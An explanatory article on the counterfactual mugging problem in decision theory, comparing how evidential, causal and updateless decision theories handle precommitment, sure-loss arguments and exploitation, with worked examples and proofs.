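# Counterfactual mugging and the search for a formal rule on when to keep a precommitment

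## What is counterfactual mugging, and what is being asked for?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The standard advice is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows this advice gets one answer before a coin lands and the opposite answer afterwards, and decision theorists disagree about which answer it should act on. The usual form of the problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

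### The problem

An agent meets Omega, a being that never lies and that predicts people's decisions with great reliability. Omega says it has just tossed a fair coin that came up tails, so it is asking the agent for $100. It adds that on heads it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent's choice now will affect nothing else in the world.

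From a standpoint before the toss, paying looks like an excellent bet. For an agent that would pay on tails, Nesov works the sum like this:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that would refuse loses nothing on tails and receives nothing on heads, so its expected gain is $0. An agent that would pay does better by a wide margin. Paying still has the higher expected gain with a perfect predictor and any probability of heads above 1 in 101, or with a fair coin and an Omega that is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

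Once the coin has landed, all of this seems irrelevant, because the agent knows that it will not get the $10,000 and that paying would leave it $100 poorer.

Decision theorists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before the relevant fact is known (here, the result of the toss) and *ex post* if it is made after. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes an observation, and *updating* means revising them in light of that observation. The two probabilities of 1/2 in the sum above belong to the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post from 2009, points out that they hold only until Omega reports the toss.

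| Standpoint | Pay when asked | Refuse when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (coin unknown) | $4,950 | $0 |
| Ex post (coin known to be tails) | −$100 | $0 |

Nesov rules out the easy solutions. An agent that knew about the game in advance could make a *precommitment*, a decision fixed beforehand about what to do later. For instance, it could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega's request. But the agent first hears of the game when Omega announces the result, so it has no chance to sign such a contract. The offer is also made only once. When a reader replied that he would pay only if there were going to be more rounds, the answer was that Omega leaves the galaxy as soon as the transaction is over, and a postscript saying so was added to the post.

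The same postscript also addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. On that view, an agent might pay so that its copies in the heads branches get rich. To close this loophole, the postscript specifies that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all branches. Such a coin can still be fair in the sense that the calculation requires. One commenter's example is whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even. The digit could not have been different, but someone who has not computed it has no reason to think either answer more likely.

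### Why the two standard theories refuse

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the two best-known accounts of what it means for an act to have a high expected value. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes both. An EDT agent evaluates each act by conditioning on the statement that it performs that act, and looks for the act that would be the best news about the outcome. A CDT agent counts only what the act causes. Formally, it takes a causal graph of the situation, cuts the links between its action and the action's causes, sets the action to the one it is evaluating, and works out what follows.

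The two come apart in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states compactly. An agent gets the first of two boxes whatever it does, and may also take the second, which holds a small sum. A very accurate predictor has put a large sum in the first box if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second. CDT agents take both boxes, since the contents are already settled, and EDT agents take one, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes. (Taking one box is excellent news about what is in it.)

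In counterfactual mugging the difference vanishes. Let E stand for everything the agent has observed, including the tails. Then the two theories score an act *a* as follows, where the sum runs over outcomes *o* with value U(*o*), and do(*a*) marks a causal intervention:

- EDT: V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, E) × U(*o*)
- CDT: V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), E) × U(*o*)

Given tails, the probability of receiving $10,000 is zero whether the agent pays or refuses. Paying therefore scores −$100 and refusing scores $0. Learning what was predicted would not change these scores, because the prediction affects the payout only on heads.

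Several commenters under Nesov's post looked for a causal reason to pay. If Omega predicts by running a perfect simulation of the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and if it is the simulation, paying causes the original to receive $10,000. A CDT agent that cares about the original's money should therefore pay if it thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that it is the simulation. This argument only works if Omega simulates the agent, and a reply in the same thread points out that Omega might instead predict the decision by checking which decision theory the agent follows.

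Both kinds of agent would nevertheless have signed the contract if they had heard of the game before the toss. An agent that has signed must choose on tails between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it pays the $100, whichever theory it follows. Omega can foresee this, so signing has an expected value of $4,950, while not signing is worth nothing. The EDT agent treats its signature as evidence that Omega will predict payment, and the CDT agent treats it as a cause of that prediction, as long as Omega predicts after the signing. According to LessWrong's reference article on the problem, people generally agree that an agent able to precommit should do so, and they argue only about the agent that did not. Without a contract, the agent refuses to hand over the $100, even though before the toss it would have paid a lawyer up to $4,950 to bind it to do so.

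One response is to let the agent choose a *policy*, a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that this does not have the desired effect if the agent ranks policies after conditioning on what it has seen. Knowing that the coin shows tails, the agent scores the policy of paying at −$100 and the policy of refusing at $0. An *updateful* agent performs the action that is best given everything it now knows, so it refuses. An *updateless* agent finds the policy that is best by its prior and then performs the action that policy assigns to its actual observation, so it pays. It still knows that the coin shows tails, but it uses that knowledge only to look up its action, not to rescore the policies. Wei Dai built updateless decision theory (UDT) on this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*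 (August 2009), with counterfactual mugging as the first example.

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a similar, better-known puzzle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky retells in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A selfish traveller is dying in the desert, and an equally selfish driver who is expert at reading faces offers him a lift in return for $100 on arrival. The driver can see that the traveller will have no motive to pay once in town, and so leaves him in the desert. A traveller who is disposed to pay gets the lift and benefits himself, since he is alive in town when the payment is due. LessWrong's article calls such cases "all-upside" and counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", because in the mugging the benefit goes to a possible self that the paying agent knows to be unreal. Someone could therefore consistently pay the driver but refuse to pay Omega.

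*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that doesn't need a strange being with a strange offer. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it. Bob, who knows how Alice behaves, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if Alice shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so Bob states a probability of 1 and she loses a full dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, against 25 cents for never showing anything. An Alice who has just drawn a low card is like the agent who has just heard "tails". She can save 25 cents by showing it, and her only reason not to is that being someone who shows low cards would have cost her more if she had drawn a high card, which she knows she did not.

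### The demand for a rule

Yudkowsky, whose version swaps heads and tails and raises the stakes to $1,000 and $1,000,000, held that "Yes" is the only reflectively consistent answer to Omega. He meant that an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself into one that pays. He wrote that explaining informally why one must pay was easy but not the same as exhibiting an algorithm, and he admitted that he had no general theory that gives that answer. He wanted a formal account of how the decision an agent would make in one state of knowledge can determine its decision in another, using probabilities for events whose outcome it has since learned.

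The informal explanations break down when examined closely. In the discussion below Nesov's post, one commenter proposed to take any action to which his past self would have precommitted, given perfect knowledge and his current preferences. He soon realised that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin was going to land tails, and so would have precommitted to nothing. Another commenter generalised the point: the best precommitment is to refuse given what the agent knows when Omega asks, but to pay given what it would have known before the toss. "Do what you would have precommitted to" therefore doesn't settle whether to pay until someone specifies what the earlier self knew.

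The clearest statement of what is missing comes from a later exchange in the same thread, where a commenter asked for a formal account of ["exactly how, when, and why you should or should not stick to your precommitment"]. He guessed that the original motive came from AI design, where nothing separate from the decision theory decides whether to apply it on a given day. The agent is its decision theory, so it cannot be instructed to "follow the theory, except when it seems silly".

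The commenter saw a problem with either choice. An agent that pays knowingly gives up $100 for no possible benefit. An agent that refuses has a decision theory that prefers an expected value of $0 to one of $4,950, and it already has this preference when Omega examines it before the coin toss. Postponing the decision until after the toss does not help, because Omega predicts what the agent will decide. If the agent would refuse, it loses as much expected value as if it had publicly vowed to do so.

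His opponent in the exchange denied that there was anything to resolve. He argued that someone writing an AI before the toss should bind it to pay, but someone who is unbound when asked to pay, after the coin has landed tails, should refuse. He compared it to a lottery ticket with a positive expected value, which is worth buying before the draw and worthless once it has lost. The comparison leaves out the predictor. Omega sets the prize by forecasting whether the agent would pay after losing, and no lottery does that. Still, this answer shows only that a disposition to refuse loses money in expectation before the toss. It does not tell an agent looking at tails why it should care about that loss. The commenter who made the demand conceded this, and said it was the question he wanted a theory to answer. He added that anyone can advise an agent to avoid the pathological choice, but a proposed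 rule must do so without producing new pathologies as bad as the old one.

Chris Leong and the forum user Cousin_it independently devised a variant that makes refusal harder to defend. In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, which LessWrong's article also describes, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updateful agent ends up with nothing, because it sees that paying can't affect the prize for the side that came up, and so refuses either way. An agent that pays either way ends up with $9,900. Knowing which side came up is therefore not, in general, a safe reason to ignore the other one. The original problem stays open because an agent that pays on tails there ends up $100 behind one that refuses.

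### Repeated offers

The opponent's second defence was that the one-off case is a poor test because real agents make many decisions. He preferred a version in which the chance comes round every day, with a penny for a beggar on some days and a gold coin from a god on others. An agent that gives the penny can reason that it comes out ahead over time, even on a day when it can't get the gold coin. If paying $100 today secured the full $4,950 of one more round, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of another round was above roughly 2 per cent, a threshold that another commenter worked out.

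Repetition alone does not make later rewards depend on paying now. On heads, Omega's payment depends on what it predicts the agent would do in that round, and it need not consult the agent's record. An agent could refuse today, resolve to pay from tomorrow, and still collect in later rounds if the resolution is genuine. LessWrong's article suggests that CDT agents would pay in the recurrent version, but this holds only if paying now causes more favourable predictions later, for example because Omega forecasts from past behaviour or because paying builds a habit.

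Even if that link holds, an updateful agent has no motive to pay in the last round. Suppose it knows that there will be exactly ten rounds. If the tenth toss lands tails, there is no future round to protect, so the agent refuses. Omega foresees this and therefore pays nothing if the tenth toss lands heads. Paying in the ninth round cannot improve the prediction for the tenth, since Omega already knows that the agent will refuse there, so the agent refuses in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. The agent earns nothing from the series, while an agent that always paid would earn 10 × $4,950 = $49,500 in expectation.

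The defender of repetition answered that he would never trust himself to estimate the odds of another round, so nothing would unravel for him. He had a point, because if every round had the same 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, there would be no last round for the argument to start from. But agents die, and the commenter on the other side had pointed out that the observable universe will end too. At some stage the agent will think further rounds too unlikely to justify paying $100, and it can foresee this now. Omega knows that the agent will refuse at that stage, and the refusal spreads back to earlier rounds, just as it does when the tenth round is known to be the last. To avoid this, the agent would always have to believe that its dealings with Omega had a fair chance of continuing. The defender himself fell back on the need for some outside precommitment, because wanting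 the $10,000 no longer motivates the agent to pay once the coin shows tails. In the last round the agent faces a single request with nothing to follow, which is the case that Nesov described.

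## What does it mean to exploit a decision theory?

An agent that pays Omega in a single round loses $100 and knows it will get nothing in return, so critics say its decision theory leaves it open to exploitation. Defenders of paying say the same of an agent that refuses, because before the coin toss it would have paid a lawyer thousands of dollars for a contract forcing it to pay Omega. The two sides mean different things by "exploitation", and there are at least four meanings to distinguish.

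### Four kinds of loss

A *sure loss* is a set of choices that leaves the agent worse off in every possible state than doing nothing would. Philosophers call a set of bets with this effect a Dutch book. Leading to a sure loss is the most damaging thing one can show about a rule, because we can tell that the agent should have done nothing without knowing which state is actual. Paying Omega is not a sure loss, since an agent disposed to pay loses $100 on tails but gains $10,000 on heads.

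The payer loses money in the branch that occurred, but so does anyone who insures a house that never burns down, and a rule against all such losses would forbid insurance. Critics object more narrowly that the homeowner pays the premium before knowing whether there will be a fire, while the payer in counterfactual mugging already knows how the coin landed. They reject judging the choice ex ante at all, so no calculation from the prior can answer their objection.

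An agent can also lose because its prior was wrong. Suppose the coin lands heads only once in 200 tosses, but the agent believes it is fair. The agent values its disposition to pay at $4,950, but the true value is (1/200) × $10,000 − (199/200) × $100 = −$49.50. A single tails wouldn't reveal the mistake, since a fair coin lands tails half the time. Abram Demski points out in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that in mixed-upside cases like this one, whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on the prior.

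Finally, an agent is *manipulable* if an opponent who knows its rule can gain at its expense by moving first or by choosing what the agent learns. Nesov's Omega gains nothing, because it loses an average of $4,950 per game to anyone who pays. A less honest opponent could profit. A commenter on Demski's post imagines an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and promises a prize if the statement is true. An agent that pays would lose its money every time, even if it was unsure about each statement. Impostors and blackmailers might also profit from an agent known to pay.

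An agent that pays Omega in the original problem always loses money in the branch that occurred. It loses because of a wrong prior only if the coin or the predictor differs from what it assumed, and it is manipulated only if someone other than Omega is running the game.

### Why the best policy is never a sure loss

The defence against sure loss is general, and the proof is short. Let each state *s* describe facts that do not vary with the agent's policy, such as how the coin lands, and let P(*s*) be the prior probability of that state. Let u(π, *s*) be the agent's total gain or loss in state *s* if it has policy π, including whatever predictors do because they foresee π. The value of a policy by the prior is then

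EU(π) = Σ P(*s*) × u(π, *s*)

Suppose one available policy is to do nothing, which has a payoff of 0 in every state and therefore an expected value of 0. Let π* be a policy with the highest expected value under the prior.

1. Since π* is at least as good as doing nothing, EU(π*) ≥ 0.
2. If π* were a sure loss, u(π*, *s*) would be negative in every state.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so EU(π*) would be a weighted average of negative numbers, and therefore negative.
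4. That contradicts step 1, so π* is not a sure loss.

By the same argument, if π* loses money in some state that has positive probability, it must make money in another such state.

The proof uses the agent's own probabilities, so it may not protect an agent whose probabilities are wrong. If an agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 when the coin in fact has two tails, it will lose $100 in every state that was really possible. Its policy still passes because the agent's calculation includes a gain that was never possible. The proof also assumes that the agent can avoid any loss by doing nothing. A threat to harm the agent unless it hands over money removes that option, and then even the best policy may lose in every state. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent chooses a whole policy and carries it out. An agent that instead picks the act that looks best at each step can end up with a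 sure loss, even though no single step looked like a mistake.

### Extracting money from a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a case in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money, although it could have walked away with what it had. Earning less than the followers of another theory is not enough to count as a failure, since for any theory one can invent a problem that rewards people for following a different one. Newcomb's problem does not make a CDT agent lose money voluntarily. The agent expects the second box to be empty, so it would never pay more to play than the small sum it will collect.

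In their scenario, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't foresee. Any box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so he should expect 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 from buying. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

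A CDT agent reasons that his choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so he uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box contains money with probability 1/2 or more. He values that box at at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and buys it. Once he has paid, he can infer from his choice that the box is probably empty, and he agrees with the seller that it was worth less than a dollar.

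So far the buyer loses only on average. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, and he forecasts his own later choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He has then lost $0.20 in every state, though he would have lost nothing by declining both offers.

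He would have avoided this by comparing whole policies on Monday, because buying nothing beats cancelling by 20 cents whatever the boxes contain. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an agent policy-CDT if on Tuesday it follows the policy it would have committed to on Monday. Such an agent keeps its 20 cents, but it still buys a box in the original scenario, where there is only one decision to make. It would lose a dollar there every time to a seller who predicted perfectly. The proof above does not protect the agent in that scenario, because the proof requires the payoff to include the seller's response to the agent's policy, and the agent instead treats her prediction as a state with a fixed probability.

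It is also hard to specify which earlier moment policy-CDT should use to choose the agent's plan. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have committed to at its first decision, it takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday could still affect the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes after the scan, so it takes both boxes.

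A CDT buyer never strictly prefers to protect himself by tossing a coin, and a seller who can see him toss it could respond by emptying both boxes. She also doesn't need to be right three times in four. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can exploit him by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. With an accuracy of 55 per cent, she could use $2.10. The buyer would then value at least one box at 5 cents or more above its price, but lose 5.5 cents on average.

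Another defence concerns what an agent controls. Wolfgang Schwarz presents it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, where he discusses an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent first plays a small Newcomb game. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent then has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. A CDT agent that trusts the predictor will bet on "right" at that point. Yet whichever boxes it takes first, making the opposite choice in both rounds would have earned it $50 more, whatever the prediction was.

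Ahmed concludes that this undermines the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that taking both is better whatever they contain. Schwarz replies that the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people can each make the best choice available to them and still both end up worse off than if they had both chosen differently.

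This is a fair defence of paying the 20 cents on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves note that an agent following EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday. But the defence only shifts the blame to the agent's choice on Tuesday. That single decision loses 25 cents on average, and the agent can't blame the loss on another self.

This does not show that an agent should pay Omega. An EDT agent declines the seller's boxes and still refuses to pay the $100 on tails. Oesterheld and Conitzer also accept that an agent may foreseeably change its mind after an event that removes its influence over the outcome, or that stops its choice from being evidence about the outcome. Omega's announcement that the coin landed tails is such an event, but nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday.

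### What refusing costs

In the original problem, refusing costs the agent money only if it can act before the toss, when it would pay up to $4,950 for a contract binding it to pay. Suppose a lawyer charges $4,000 for one. The refuser signs and ends up with $6,000 on heads and −$4,100 on tails, for an expected gain of $950. An agent that would have paid without a contract ends up with $10,000 on heads and −$100 on tails. The buyer still gains on heads, so the contract is not a sure loss, but whichever way the coin lands, the buyer is $4,000 worse off than an agent whose decision rule tells it to pay without a contract.

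Yudkowsky and Soares base an argument on this kind of waste in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed, including inside a predictor. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. A refuser will reject that step because the contract improves Omega's prediction, whereas paying after tails cannot improve anything the agent can still receive. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way.

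The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a stronger case against refusing. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side, so payers end up with $9,900 in both states and refusers with $0. Yet once the agent knows the result and takes its answer on the other side as given, refusing looks better by $100, just as defecting does to each prisoner in the original dilemma. The agent gets $10,000 instead of $9,900 if it would have paid on the other side, and $0 instead of −$100 if it would have refused.

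One objection is that the two answers are correlated. An agent that reasons the same way on heads and on tails can take its payment as evidence that it would have paid on the other side, and so that it will receive $10,000. It then pays to get money in the actual world, without caring about any counterfactual self. In counterfactual mugging there is no prize on tails, so the agent lacks that motive and can consistently pay in the symmetric game but refuse in the original.

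The reply is to make the stakes unequal by having Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Because the requests now differ, an agent that decides consistently might not give both the same answer, and it has to compare complete policies.

| Policy | Heads ($100 asked) | Tails ($200 asked) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,800 | $9,850 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
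| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$200 | $4,900 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This reply is weaker than it looks, because an EDT agent does not need its answers to be identical. On heads, it pays $100 if doing so raises the probability that it would have paid on tails by more than 1 percentage point, since 1 per cent of the $10,000 prize is $100. On tails, where it is asked for $200, the threshold is 2 points. An agent willing to pay $100 for this prize would very probably pay $200 too, so the two answers are still correlated. An agent ends up with nothing if it treats its answer on the other side of the coin as fixed, as a CDT agent does. The symmetric game is strong evidence against reasoning that way, but an EDT agent can still refuse to pay the original Omega.

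### Paying not to know

EDT agents have a different weakness, which is that they will sometimes pay to avoid information. Normally this makes no sense. Let V(*a* | *e*) be the expected value of act *a* after learning *e*. An argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s compares deciding after learning with deciding before:

Σ P(*e*) × max V(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × V(*a* | *e*)

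Each maximum is over the available acts. The left side is for the agent that learns *e* before choosing. It cannot be smaller than the right side, because whatever *e* turns out to be, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without the information. Free information should therefore never make the agent expect to do worse.

The argument assumes that looking does not change what the acts are worth, but it can when a predictor is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent that sees a full box B takes both, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The predictor foresees this, so the agent will almost certainly find box B empty and leave with $1,000.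 If the agent could wear a blindfold, and the predictor forecast its blindfolded choice, it would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take only box B and expect about $1,000,000. It would pay up to about $999,000 for the blindfold.

Counterfactual mugging gives an EDT agent the same motive. Suppose Omega lets the agent answer before revealing the coin, and has based its prediction on that answer. The agent would say yes, since this is good evidence that it will receive $10,000 on heads. After hearing "tails" it would say no, so it would pay up to $4,950 to answer before hearing the result. An updateless agent would pay nothing to answer early, because it gives the same answer before or after hearing the result.

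In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post by Martín Soto, Yudkowsky writes that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody punishes it for knowing. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but he thinks it is hard to decide which actions should depend on what they learn. Letting an action depend on new information helps the agent respond well in some situations but lets opponents exploit it in others. The agent has to weigh these effects using its prior, so agents with different priors will reach different answers.

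An agent may also avoid information for reasons that aren't the fault of its decision rule. Neth (2023) points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization, the standard way of revising probabilities on evidence. An agent that is unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. For example, someone who expects to misread a medical test may do better without it. Paying to avoid information therefore counts against a decision rule only if following the rule correctly is what makes the information harmful.

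### Two tests for a rule

These cases yield two tests:

- **No sure loss.** If the agent understands the offers it will face, and could decline them all at no cost, its choices must not leave it worse off in every state.
- **No needless payments.** The agent must not pay for a contract or for ignorance if a better rule would get it the same benefit without the fee.

The second test needs a restriction, because someone could always offer a reward for following a particular theory, which would give agents who follow any other theory a reason to pay to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair. They count a problem as fair if an agent's payoff depends only on what it does or would do, however it reaches the decision. Omega's offer is fair in this sense because it depends only on whether the agent would hand over the money.

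The CDT buyer fails the first test when he pays 20 cents on Monday. An EDT agent passes in that case, though Conitzer has published a separate Dutch book against EDT agents in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who wakes without knowing whether she has woken before. Both theories fail the second test, because their followers would buy the lawyer's contract before the toss. An agent that adopts the best policy according to its prior, and reliably carries it out, passes both tests. It would pass even with an absurd prior, since neither test depends on where the probabilities came from.

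## When does updateless decision theory keep a precommitment?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should always adopt the best policy according to its prior and carry it out. An agent that does this doesn't need the lawyer's contract. The rule fits in one formula, from which we can work out when the agent will stick to a plan that has begun to look bad.

### The rule

An updateless agent ranks policies by the same sum that appeared in the proof about sure losses. With P(*w*) for the prior probability of state *w*, and U(*w*, π) for what policy π yields there once predictors have responded to it, the agent finds the policy π* that maximises

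Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π)

where the sum runs over all states. When it observes *o*, it performs π*(*o*), the action that π* assigns to that observation.

An updateful agent waits until it has observed *o*, and then picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(*w* | *o*) × U(*w*, *a*)

where U(*w*, *a*) is the value of doing *a* in state *w*. Any state that *o* rules out has a probability of zero in this sum. In the updateless agent's sum, the same state keeps the weight it had before.

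Wei Dai's original version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, models the agent as a program and each possible world as a larger program that may run it. The agent receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, it calculates how the world programs would run if it gave that output on that input, then gives the output with the highest expected value. It can ignore any world program that its output doesn't affect, so it never needs to update explicitly by setting a probability to zero and rescaling the others.

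### From single actions to whole policies

In this first version, now known as UDT 1.0, the agent chooses only its response to the input it has received. Dai assumed that such choices would add up to the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found a case where they don't.

Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Without communicating, each copy chooses A or B. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

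The copy that sees "1" has to estimate what its own choice implies about the other copy's choice. If it thinks choosing A implies that the other chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it instead thinks choosing A implies that the other chooses B, then choosing B implies that the other chooses A. Both options are then worth $10, so it might as well choose A. But the copy that sees "2" reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

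In UDT 1.1, Dai's repaired version, each copy compares four policies before considering its own number: A on both numbers, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, and B on 1 and A on 2. The last two are each worth $10. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, so both might settle on "A on 1, B on 2". Each then applies that policy to its own number, so one chooses A and the other chooses B.

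McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired rule as a formula. Let *f* be a mapping from inputs to outputs, E a possible history of how the world programs run, and M(*f*, E) the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*. The agent maximises

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

This calculation does not depend on any input, so, as McAllister notes, an agent that remembers the winning mapping never has to calculate an expected value again. In effect, it has made every precommitment it will ever need before it observes anything.

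A UDT 1.0 agent would also succeed if it had the right beliefs. Both copies would collect the money if the one that sees "1" believed that only A would earn it and the one that sees "2" believed that only B would. But someone would have to work out the good policy first and give the agent beliefs to match, and UDT 1.0 does not explain how the agent could arrive at those beliefs itself.

The two versions agree in counterfactual mugging because the agent has a decision to make only when it observes "tails". UDT 1.1 does not solve every coordination problem, since it relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Dai left open what should happen among agents that differ.

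### When the best policy departs from updating

In most decisions, an updateless agent does exactly what an updateful one would do. Suppose the agent observes *o*(*w*) in each state *w* and acts once there, its policy does not affect what it observes, and its payoff depends only on the state and its action there.

1. The value of a policy is then Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π(*o*(*w*))).
2. Grouping the states by observation turns this into a sum over observations, Σ P(*o*) × [Σ P(*w* | *o*) × U(*w*, π(*o*))].
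3. Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, π(*o*), so the agent can maximise the brackets one at a time.
4. The best entry for *o* is the action with the highest expected value given *o*, which is the action an updateful agent would choose.

Economists call this property *dynamic consistency*, meaning that the plan that was best beforehand is still best when the time comes to act. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, treat the result as well known and state the conditions it needs. The agent must be able to combine policies, following one on some observations and another on the rest. The result also covers only observations to which the prior gives positive probability, since an entry for an impossible observation adds nothing to the sum. According to Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Ghirardato showed in 2002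 that a converse also holds in a standard setting, where Bayesian updating is equivalent to a form of dynamic consistency.

Dai's own example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red, and its score is log *q* if the ball is red and log(1 − *q*) if it is white. The policy's choice of *q* after a red first ball affects the score only in orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so the average score across them is (4/9) log *q* + (5/9) log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 4/9. Bayesian updating gives the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red.

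The proof depends on the agent maximising expected value with a single prior. Lim and Park point out that an agent who instead guards against the worst case across several priors may make a plan and then want to abandon it on seeing the data, even though no predictor is involved.

For an agent with a single prior, the two rules can prescribe different actions only if the agent's payoff depends on what it would do on an observation it does not make. A bracket then contains more than one entry of the policy, and step 3 fails. In Dai's two-copy case, each copy's payoff depends on the response to a number it doesn't see.

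Problems in which the policy affects what the agent sees, such as those with transparent boxes, fit the same description. Suppose that in some state policy π₁ would lead the agent to see *o*₁, and policy π₂ would lead it to see *o*₂ instead. Let π₃ copy π₁ on *o*₁ and π₂ on *o*₂. If whether the agent sees an observation depended only on how it would respond to that observation, π₃ would lead it to see both at once. So what the agent sees must depend partly on how it would respond to an observation it does not see.

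This gives a test for whether an updateless agent keeps a plan, at least where its policy doesn't affect what it observes. The test compares two policies that differ only in how they respond to observation *o*: one keeps the plan, and the other does whatever looks best given *o*. Let L be what the agent loses by keeping the plan in the states where it observes *o*, and G what it gains by doing so in all other states, both weighted by prior probability. The agent keeps the plan if G is greater than L. If nothing in the other states depends on its response to *o*, G is zero, and the agent drops any plan for which L is positive.

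### Omega's offer and the card game

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays when told "tails" loses $100 on tails, so its expected loss is L = 0.5 × $100 = $50. The same policy earns it $10,000 on heads, so its expected gain is G = 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The expected net gain is G − L = $4,950.

The disagreement arises entirely because the prize on heads depends on Omega's prediction. Suppose Omega paid everyone $10,000 on heads, whatever it predicted. The policy of paying on tails would still be worth $4,950, but a policy of refusing would be worth $5,000. G would be zero, and an updateless agent would refuse.

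The card game in *Embedded Agency* also passes this test, though no one in it is asked for money. Alice loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is the probability Bob gives to her card being high. Bob loses *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. He knows her policy, so he says 1/2 if she hides her card whether it is high or low. If her policy is to hide only one of the two, he can always tell which card she has.

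| Alice's policy | Loss on high card | Loss on low card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low, hide high | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show high, hide low | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
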